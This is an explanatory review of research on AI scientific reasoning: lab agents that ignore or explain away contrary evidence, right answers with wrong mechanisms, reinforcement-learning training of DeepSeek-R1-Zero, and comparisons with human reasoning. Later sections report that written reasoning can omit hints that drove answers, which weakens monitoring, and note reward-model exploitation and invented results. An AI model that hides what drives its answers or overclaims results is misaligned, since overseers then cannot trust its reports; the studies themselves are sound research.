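Bao and colleagues suspect that much of the cause is that scientists tend not to publish failed experiments, so models' training data seldom includes them. But many null findings are published. In medicine and social science, about a quarter of abstracts contain at least one null statement. Null predictions are much rarer, but human authors still made them in about 1% of papers, so a model that matched that rate would sometimes make them too.

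The drop from 1% to almost nothing could occur because models give the most likely answer every time. If 99 papers in 100 predict an effect, an effect is the best guess for nearly every puzzle, and a model that always gives its best guess will almost never propose a null. Bao's team took one response per model for each paper. Taking a hundred would show whether nulls also appear among the less likely answers.

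Training that rewards agreeable answers is another possible cause, because "A has no effect on B" is an unwelcome reply to someone who asks how A affects B. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Null hypotheses fell by 71% in Qwen3-4B and 91% in Ministral-3B but rose by 3% in OLMo-3-7B. The team sees no consistent pattern, but the two large drops suggest that this training can suppress null hypotheses in some models. The comparison can't show whether rewarding agreeable answers caused the drops, because the same training changes much else about a model.

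Reasoning at length doesn't seem to help models propose more nulls. The six reasoning models in the 10,000-paper sample were all among the seven that proposed the fewest, even though reasoning models had the most diverse ideas overall. Five of the six came from OpenAI, whose direct-answering GPT-4o proposed just as few, so OpenAI's training could be the reason. But DeepSeek's reasoning model also proposed fewer nulls than its direct-answering one.

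Models can formulate a null hypothesis, so inability doesn't explain why they rarely propose one. Bao and colleagues needed 1,000 examples to train the software that detected nulls, and o3-mini wrote them on request. When the instructions didn't ask for a null, the same model proposed one for only one of the 10,000 papers. Models therefore strongly tend to predict effects, but we can't tell from these studies how much of that tendency comes from the published record, from later training or from a way of thinking that scientists don't share.

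## Laboratory agents: 25,000 runs examined step by step

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how language-model agents test hypotheses and respond to the results in laboratory work. They ran agents more than 25,000 times and labeled the individual steps in about 620 of the traces. They concluded that agents can carry out scientific procedures but don't reason the way good science requires.

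The tasks came from eight domains. Four mainly require carrying out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. Three require forming and testing hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and inferring the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule from ingredients that can be bought, falls between the two groups.

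The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each ran with two simple scaffolds. ReAct prompts the model to write down its thinking before each action, while the other scaffold only passes on the model's tool calls. The coded traces all come from ReAct runs, because those contain explicit reasoning.

### Identifying the ions in a solution

In one task, the agent receives a simulated solution and has to identify the positively charged ions in it, a standard exercise in introductory chemistry. It can add reagents, filter out solids, measure acidity and see what colour the solution turns a flame. It can also look up the possible ions and the colours of the solids they form. The software calculates every result from thermodynamic data, so the agent can try combinations nobody scripted. The sample is limited, and a flame test uses a millilitre of it.

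Suppose the solution contains lead, but silver is also on the list of possible ions. The agent adds hydrochloric acid and a white solid forms. It guesses silver, although lead would also give a white solid. To check, it adds potassium chromate to a fresh portion of the sample. Silver should give a brick-red solid and lead a yellow one. The solid is yellow, so the agent changes its answer to lead.

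Ríos-García's scheme would code this run roughly as follows:

| What happens | Label | Link to other steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds acid | Test | – |
| A white solid forms | Evidence | Result of the first test |
| "It could be silver" | Hypothesis | Drawn from the evidence |
| The agent adds chromate | Test | Tests the silver hypothesis |
| A yellow solid forms | Evidence | Result of the second test |
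| "Silver would have been red" | Judgment | Contradicts the silver hypothesis |
| "It must be lead" | Hypothesis | Update of the silver hypothesis |

Another label, commitment, marks a point where the agent has settled on an answer without enough support. The steps and links form a graph, and the researchers searched it for good and bad patterns. If the agent had never referred to the yellow solid again, the graph would show evidence that no later step used. If it had submitted silver straight after adding the acid, the graph would show an untested hypothesis.

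The real agents often failed at this task. With ReAct, Claude got the full list of ions right in 60% of runs with three to five common candidates and in 28% of runs with 15 or more. GPT-4o's rates were 6% and 0%.

### What the agents did with their evidence

The table shows how many traces contained each pattern. Ríos-García and colleagues give overall rates for most of the patterns and separate rates for each model:

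| Pattern | Overall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | – | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

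In one failed run, Claude asked for molecules with a given chemical formula and received 20 candidates, including the right one. It then guessed structures one at a time without going back to the list. In another failed run, it proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment had shown only three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

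Agents behaved similarly across very different tasks. In every group of domains, they used several independent tests to check a hypothesis in at most 10% of traces, and the mix of steps didn't change on harder versions of a task. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason the same way whatever the task demands. However, agents ignored evidence less often on tasks that required hypotheses, where evidence matters more (60% of traces), than on procedural tasks (82%).

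### What the percentages count

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one result that the agent never used, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files, so an agent that makes more checks has more chances to leave a result unused. This may be why Claude, which made the most tool calls and solved the most tasks, had a higher rate than GPT-OSS.

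The 26% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis and it had no reason to revise. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. One passage in the study's appendix gives much lower revision rates, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but only the rates in the table fit the overall figure of 26%. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that an AI faced with clear contrary evidence "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". That is true of some runs but too strong as a general description.

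Another problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, including its own. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 traces and accepted 95.7% of them. This is weaker evidence that it found all the links, because a reviewer can overlook a missing link more easily than a wrong label. Claude had instructions to omit any link it was unsure about. It also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, and ion-identification runs averaged 39 messages, so it could easily have missed a connection between an early result and a late conclusion. Each missing link can make evidence look ignored or a hypothesis look untested.

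The coding can also be stricter than ordinary laboratory practice. In one example, Claude inferred parts of a molecule's structure from one kind of spectrum and then requested another kind. This counted as an untested claim because Claude did not first design a test of the inference, but many chemists would probably also want to see the second spectrum.

The study shows that agents fall short of a norm of good science based partly on Popper's account of refutation. It remains unclear whether they fall further short than people do, because the researchers coded no human traces for comparison, and Li and colleagues' comparison with people thinking aloud used different categories. People would fall short too, since the BigTrak students often experimented without a stated hypothesis. But Dunbar's molecular biologists concentrated on unexpected results, so scientists working in a group may be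 much better than these agents at noticing contrary evidence. Researchers could settle the question by asking chemists to think aloud while solving the same ion problems, then coding their transcripts in the same way.

### How much the model and the scaffold matter

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined why some agents succeeded more often than others. They estimated each model's abilities from multiple-choice questions about every domain, some testing knowledge and some testing reasoning. They then used a statistical model to predict success from these abilities, the task's domain and difficulty, the scaffold, and the level of detail in the tool instructions.

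Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that the statistical model explained, domain and difficulty for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the tool instructions for 0.1%. The study's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the language model as a whole, but that figure covers only reasoning. Knowledge and reasoning together accounted for 45.2%.

Such shares depend on how much each factor varied in the experiment. The three language models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds were both very simple. If a study of runners included children and Olympic athletes but only two similar pairs of shoes, shoes would appear to hardly matter. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test more elaborate scaffolds, such as those that plan ahead or divide work among several agents.

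The choice of scaffold also had some large effects that the 1.5% doesn't show. GPT-OSS built none of the catalyst surfaces correctly with ReAct and all of them with the other scaffold. On the easiest synthesis plans, its success rate was 5% with ReAct and 78% without it. Formatting errors are a likely cause, since 41% of the model's traces contained malformed responses. Claude did better with ReAct on medium-difficulty ion identification, succeeding in 46% of runs compared with 22% without it. The statistical model uses the same scaffold effect for every language model, so effects in opposite directions partly cancel out.

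In another experiment, the researchers replayed part of an earlier run, either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, and let the agent continue from there. When agents had to train a program to predict material properties, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve their results. On the ion, spectrum and synthesis-planning tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. Replaying nearly all of a failed run sharply reduced success on the ion and spectrum tasks, to 12% or less.

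Ríos-García and colleagues see this as further evidence that better context can't repair the agents' reasoning. But the first steps of an ion-identification run are probably lookups or routine tests, so a person might not gain much from them either. The experiment also measured only whether agents succeeded, so it can't support the abstract's claim that the same reasoning patterns persisted when agents received nearly complete successful runs.

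The agents were also unreliable on the ion and spectrum tasks, where the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Part of this drop occurs because the chances multiply, so even an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has only a 4.7% chance of six successes in a row.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have overtaken all three that the study tested. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completes 68.1% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, which come from researchers' own work. That score measures results, so it doesn't show whether the model handles evidence better than the older models did. GPT-OSS, which the study tested, reasons before it answers, so Science News isn't quite right that nobody had yet tried reasoning models on Ríos-García's tasks. However, GPT-OSS's formatting errors make it a poor representative of such models.

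No full repeat of the study on 2026 models seems to exist. The closest is *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), which applied similar coding to three runs of an agent based on GPT-5.5. The agent had to find out which crystal structures a simulation favours for a family of compounds, and why. Tests made up 83% of its coded steps, and none was an explicit change of belief. The agent stated only a handful of hypotheses and followed each with a test. This suggests that a newer model can also run many experiments without writing down how the results affect its ideas, though the agent may still have taken them into account.

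*DISCERN* (2026) tested how newer models judge evidence and found a different kind of failure. When the data were sound, the models accepted them in only 19 of 64 evaluations. Astra accepted them 12.5% of the time and Opus 62.5%. These models were too suspicious of good evidence, whereas Ríos-García's agents often failed to use it. The models also differed in how they responded to criticism of their hypotheses. DeepSeek conceded at least one point in 41.7% of cases and Opus in 5.9%, though a concession doesn't necessarily lead to a better hypothesis. In contrast to Ríos-García's finding, the models' scientific judgment depended strongly on the task.

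*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured failures to revise more directly. It examined 243 runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, on the altered physical laws in *NewtonBench*. In 15.7% of the runs, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but didn't revise the hypothesis. In 25.1%, it made claims that its data didn't support. These rates aren't comparable with Ríos-García's, because the definitions and tasks differ, but they show that the problem continued after the models of 2025.

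### Right results from wrong physics

An agent can also get a result that looks right but explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this in 28 runs of a particle-physics simulation. In the simulation, muons and electrons produce flashes of light as they pass a light detector embedded in ice. The agent has to find a feature of the photons' arrival times that distinguishes muons from electrons.

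One way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and a short stretch of its path sends light directly at the detector, so the flash starts sharply.

Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 20 of the runs. In five of them it received only the research question and practical details, and in three of those five it calculated a similar-sounding measure. This was the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of the time between the first and last photon. At 10 metres it separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed this to electrons producing a sharper start to the flash, but their own data showed the opposite.

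The high figure for electrons comes from photons that arrive late. If 19 photons are spread evenly over 10 nanoseconds, five of them, or 26%, arrive in the first quarter of that time. If one more photon arrives at 60 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 15 nanoseconds and contains 19 of the 20 photons, or 95%, although the start of the flash is no sharper. Electrons produce many more photons than muons in this simulation, so they also produce more late ones.

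At greater distances, fewer photons reach the detector and the effect disappears. At 25 metres, both particles averaged 0.51, and in a larger sample the difference reversed. The agents' explanation gives no reason to expect this, because a sharper flash from electrons should remain sharper farther away, but someone who knew about the stragglers could have predicted it. As with the orbit models, a good fit to the data did not prove that the mechanism was right. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* argues that this problem is general.

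In the fourth case, Eulig gave five agents a false hint that electrons have the larger share of early photons. All five checked the claim and rejected it. One then chose another measure and defended it by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73. An agent that rejects a false claim after checking it can still make another claim that its own data contradict in the same run.

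Eulig counts four such cases in Claude's 20 runs and three in eight runs of two other models. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website gives four for the other models. The difference is probably one run that the full paper treats as an ordinary failure because its result didn't hold even under the conditions the agent had tested. The numbers are small either way. In the three runs without a hint, the false explanation also concerned a secondary measure and wasn't the agent's main answer.

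Claude could do the work once it had the right measure. All five agents given the formula used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres. Another five followed a fixed procedure that required them to test three distances and challenge their conclusions. None of them defended a false explanation, but only one chose the share of early photons as its main measure. The other four calculated that share over at least 5 nanoseconds, too long to pick out the sharp start of a muon's flash, and then discarded it.

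Eulig proposes testing an agent's claim under conditions it didn't use, and recalculating the result when the right measure is known. Together, the two checks caught all seven cases, although Eulig tried them only on the runs that had revealed the problem.

### Protocols that impose the missing steps

Other automated research systems have had similar problems. Eulig cites a 2025 evaluation of the AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, in which 42% of the experiments failed and the system's own review scores did not reveal invented results. In 2026 the system's developers listed further weaknesses, including invented methods and bugs presented as insights. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which agents overstated their conclusions, stuck to familiar assumptions, or changed direction without following up on their findings.

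One response is to make the agent keep better records. DENDRAL, a program that began in 1965, proposed molecular structures and eliminated those that didn't fit the spectra, and people could inspect every step. Takahara and Mizoguchi try to make language-model agents similarly transparent with their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register with its estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at 80% or more and refuted at 20% or less, and it can shelve one it can't test further.

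In one run, the agent suggested that the electronic states of certain metal atoms determine how the atoms are arranged in a crystal. Its confidence in the idea fell from 50% to 14% after its tests, so it marked the idea as refuted. It then proposed a refined version, and its confidence in that fell from 58% to 18%. With the protocol, GPT-5.5 changed its belief 78% of the time after recording evidence, whereas the agent without the protocol never recorded a change of belief.

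The protocol makes that step nearly automatic, because agents attach evidence in order to change a probability. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 can follow the procedure and leave a clear record, but not that the procedure leads to better science, since Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't compare the quality of the two agents' conclusions. The agent also judges its own evidence. It never overturned a hypothesis it had initially rated above 70%, and the researchers note that it may have been too lenient in testing the hypotheses it favoured.

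Weaker models used the protocol much less. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and refined or merged them over 4.7 generations. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 6.7 hypotheses and 1.7 generations, and left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. GPT-4.1 averaged four hypotheses and 0.7 generations. In one of its three runs, it proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

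Yu and colleagues did test whether a protocol improves the results. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, marks each experiment as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each hypothesis. The agent updates its beliefs, considers four new candidates at a time and reviews the whole record before its final answer. The table shows the share of laws it identified correctly in *NewtonBench* and in a set of problems about enzyme reactions:

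| Model | *NewtonBench*, ReAct | *NewtonBench*, EpiCompass | Enzymes, ReAct | Enzymes, EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 69.1% | 85.2% |

Gains of up to 16 percentage points are hard to reconcile with the idea that scaffolds barely matter. They fit Ríos-García's results if the two scaffolds in that study were too alike to reveal much. EpiCompass reduced reasoning failures but didn't eliminate them. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failures to revise a hypothesis fell from 15.7% to 9.5% of *NewtonBench* runs, and unsupported claims fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Some of the improvement also came from considering more ideas. When Yu and colleagues removed the scaffold's parts one after another, losing the choice among several candidate hypotheses caused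 the largest drop on *NewtonBench*, 6.8 points.

On both sets of problems, the model that did best with ReAct gained the least from EpiCompass. But in Takahara and Mizoguchi's experiment, the strongest model used the protocol most fully. These findings are compatible, because a weak model may be unable to follow an elaborate procedure, and a strong one may already do much of what the procedure requires.

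## Reasoning trained by reward instead of human examples

Unlike scaffolds such as EpiCompass, outcome-based training doesn't prescribe a model's steps, so the model is freer to develop methods that people don't use. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025.

### How DeepSeek trained the model

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that had only gone through pretraining. The usual next stage would have been to train it to imitate worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say they skipped this stage because they suspected that a model trained on human solutions can't get much better than its examples, and that imitation would keep it from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The preprint of the same work,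 *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that people's written solutions often leave out the points where they reflect on a step or check it.

The model then worked on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek instructed it to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers, but didn't tell it how to reason. A program checked the answer, for instance by running the model's code on test cases. The model earned reward for a correct answer and for using the markers, and the content of its reasoning didn't affect the reward. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to score the answers or the reasoning steps, because models under heavy training learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

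The training method compares several attempts at the same question. The model makes 16 attempts, and attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where rᵢ is the reward it earned. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely in future and those with a negative score less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it scores 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Reward can therefore strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes a small network that had already learned to solve every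 training problem and did not change with further reinforcement learning.

### What appeared during training

Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. These scores were remarkable in early 2025, though leading models have long since passed them.

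The written reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". The model used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis of DeepSeek's reasoning models, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders what it has written.

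In the best-known example, the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring both sides twice, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then started again. The published excerpt ends soon afterwards, when the model has only squared both sides again. It shows the model reconsidering its work, but not that doing so helped it solve the equation.

The model learned to reason at greater length without being shown how, but Guo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the longer reasoning as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and the preprint attributes a jump in both accuracy and response length to this change. The surge in "wait" came at about the same time, so the sudden "aha moment" may be partly due to the extra space. Longer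 responses also contain more words of every kind, which explains part of the rise in the number of reflective words.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, which first learned from thousands of examples written in a conversational, more human style. Accuracy on the AIME fell to 59.0% after this stage, then rose to 79.8% with further training. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The finished model was far better than R1-Zero at programming contests and at following instructions, but it scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% compared with 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8% compared with 88.1%). These lower scores are weak evidence that human examples can hold a model back, since the two models also differed in several later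 stages of training.

### New methods or selected ones

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no human solutions, but V3-Base had already been trained on a great many. According to the preprint, the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and this enabled V3-Base to produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is thus very different from the small networks that learned clock arithmetic without any human text. The words "aha moment" almost certainly came from its pretraining text.

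*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) tested how much a model's starting habits matter, using Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, a player might try 6 × 9 − 4, see that it makes 50 (verification), and give up on that route (backtracking). The player might then notice that 30 is 6 less than 36 (backward chaining) and look for a way to make 36 from 4 and 9 (setting a subgoal).

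Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, already showed these habits before reinforcement learning and improved dramatically with it, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of about the same size that lacked them, improved much less. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the habits made the difference. But even models that had lacked the habits improved substantially with reinforcement learning after Gandhi and colleagues trained them on a small number of examples containing the habits. They also built a larger set of such examples from a collection of mathematical web pages. For Countdown at least, reinforcement learning seems to amplify habits that a model already has, and human text is one source of those habits.

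Yue and colleagues asked a broader question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A made-up example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
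| Success per attempt, problem A | 1% | 80% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 92% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, training appears to have taught the model a great deal. With 256 attempts, the untrained model solves both problems most of the time, while the trained model never solves problem B. Yue and colleagues found this kind of pattern across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. They conclude that all the reasoning paths in the trained models were already present in the base models, and that training narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

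The test has two limits. First, some of the successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, and someone has to check the reasoning to tell a solution from a guess. Second, "already present" needs a cut-off, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, and with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write any proof. It is reasonable to say that the base model could already produce a solution it finds once in 200 attempts, but a solution it would find once in a trillion attempts is new for any practical purpose, even if training only made it more likely.

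Repeated rounds of reward can also produce methods that a single round can't, because each round changes what the model tries next. At the start of training, a model might have almost no chance of finding a method with ten unusual steps, but it could get there if a version with two of those steps earned reward, then a version with three. This depends on how long the training lasts and whether partial versions of the method succeed. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a format for records of AI reasoning, describes the matter as contested, citing both Yue's results and a 2025 study suggesting that prolonged training may expand what a model can do.

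*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does show models going beyond the base model's range. It uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, so the result fits the view that reward mainly selects among patterns a model already has. It also suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning stalls on hard problems partly because a model gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves.

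The evidence therefore favours the view that training like R1-Zero's selects among human habits, though the main open question is whether this holds for longer training. Such selection can still produce behaviour that differs from human practice. People check a calculation once or twice because checking is tiring, but a model that is rewarded for every correct answer and not penalised for length may learn to check it twenty times.

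### Models and people thinking aloud

The largest comparison with people suggests that something like this has happened. Li and colleagues looked for 28 elements of reasoning in the traces of models and people. They grouped the elements into four categories: properties that any sound reasoning needs, such as logical coherence; control over one's own reasoning, such as choosing a strategy or noticing what one doesn't know; ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause and effect; and operations such as checking, backtracking and working backwards from the goal. The first version of the study, from November 2025, had only 54 human transcripts. The revised version has many more, and compares people with models on 30 shared problems.

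After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' reasoning than in people's. Part of the difference may arise because people thinking aloud don't mention steps they have practised many times. Even so, people more often took account of their circumstances and of their own limits.

The first version compares a person with DeepSeek-R1 on whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut from a chessboard. They can't, because the missing corners have the same colour and each domino covers one square of each colour. The person reached this argument in 166 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632, which included a false statement that the colours alternate along the diagonal and repeated checks of much of its work. On a question about health-care policy, the person used more tokens than the model (2,071 compared with 747), though the person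 was also searching the web.

Reasoning that led to wrong answers also differed from reasoning that led to right ones. The table gives average scores for three elements on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusted for length:

| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
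| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

Readers who rely on coherence will often notice a person's mistakes but usually miss a model's. In a model, a lack of checking is a better warning sign than incoherence.

The models checked themselves much less on loosely defined problems, such as dilemmas, than on problems with a definite answer. People checked themselves about as much on both, and they tracked their goals and their own limits slightly more closely when a problem was loosely defined. Li and colleagues note that one would expect this difference if models learned to check themselves from training on answers that a program can verify. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

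The elements had almost the same frequency ranking in every model. This similarity is less informative than it looks, because at least nine of the fifteen open text models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output or built on a model that was, so they probably inherited some of its reasoning patterns.

### Problems that take longer

Another way to compare methods is to measure effort. In November 2025, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which compared the length of models' written reasoning with the time people took on seven tasks. Within a task, models wrote longer reasoning for the problems that took people longer. They also wrote longer reasoning for the kinds of tasks that took people longer.

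*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extended this to abductive reasoning, which means finding a likely explanation for something. The match between people and models remained after the analysis removed the effect of question length, and was highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models tested. Removing this effect mattered because longer questions take people longer to read and might lead models to write more, which would produce a match unrelated to reasoning. Question length correlated strongly with people's response times (0.67).

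*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such matches don't show a shared process. The researchers made GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer or shorter on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning entirely. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which take people longer to add. The researchers suggest that models learn to write more about hard problems because their training data pairs hard problems with long solutions.

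Their experiment shows that the written reasoning was mostly unnecessary on those five tasks. This undermines the idea that its length measures work the model needed to do, but it doesn't explain why the length matched people's effort. Their explanation, that models copy from long example solutions, should be testable with R1-Zero, which had no example solutions after pretraining. If the length of its reasoning tracks people's response times as closely as in models trained on such solutions, copying can't be the main cause. The more likely cause would then be that some problems require more steps from any reasoner.

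### Whether written reasoning reports what determined the answer

According to MIT's McGovern Institute, the researchers who found the match in effort point out that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when its answer is right, so the actual computation probably takes place in an abstract form inside the network. Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59 also differed from how it computed the sum, but Claude gave that account only after answering. Other researchers have tested the reasoning that models write before they answer.

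Some experiments add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a certain option is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *TRACE* summarises the results of this line of work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that written reasoning can misreport what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning usually did not mention the hints they had used. So anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning can miss some of what drives its behaviour.

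Other experiments alter the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut it short or inserted mistakes in 2023, and models often gave the same answer anyway. In those cases the model probably didn't depend on the part that had changed. *Ceiling of a Task* uses a finer set of changes, including some on models at different stages of reinforcement learning, and each isolates a different way in which text might help:

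- Neutral filler of the same length keeps only the extra computing time.
- Repeating the question keeps the time and the original information, but adds no reasoning.
- Shuffling the sentences keeps every statement but destroys their order.
- Cutting the text short shows how much of it the answer needs.

If replacing the reasoning with filler did not reduce accuracy, the reasoning would be no evidence of the model's method. If filler reduced accuracy but shuffling did not, the model would be using the statements in the text without depending on the argument they seem to form.

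Written reasoning can still be informative when it has omissions or unnecessary steps. A model that leaves out a hint may still have relied on its written calculations, as Dalton's model relied on written carries when it continued a sum. Reliability can therefore vary within one piece of reasoning. Li and colleagues propose testing each element separately, for example by changing the result of a check and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important the steps in a model's reasoning appear to a judge with how important they actually are.

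A scientist's laboratory notebook has the same weakness, since it may omit the hunch that led to an experiment. But its measurements come from outside the scientist, and other people can repeat them. Likewise, an agent's tool calls and their results are better evidence of its method than the sentences it writes between them.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

R1-Zero's mixture of languages suggests that rewarding correct answers can make reasoning harder to read, and a later experiment supports this. DeepSeek trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning, and it gradually became less consistent in keeping to one language during training. When the model was also rewarded for the share of words in the right language, it stayed consistent, with about the same accuracy in mathematics and slightly lower accuracy in programming.

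Other training methods can avoid this decline. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), another language model rated how easy the reasoning was to follow. Rewarding only correct answers lowered the rating by 2.1 points on average, while rewarding reasoning that the model actually uses raised it by 1.5. The study's combined method, which rewards both, kept the reasoning readable. It scored 94.1, so the changes of 2.1 and 1.5 points are small.

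Such ratings depend on what "readable" means, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the word inconsistently. Some ask whether a person can follow the text, often using a language model to judge in the person's place. Others ask whether a weaker checker can use the text to catch bad answers. Reasoning could pass the first test and fail the second if each sentence makes sense but the text skips a crucial step that only a strong model can fill in.

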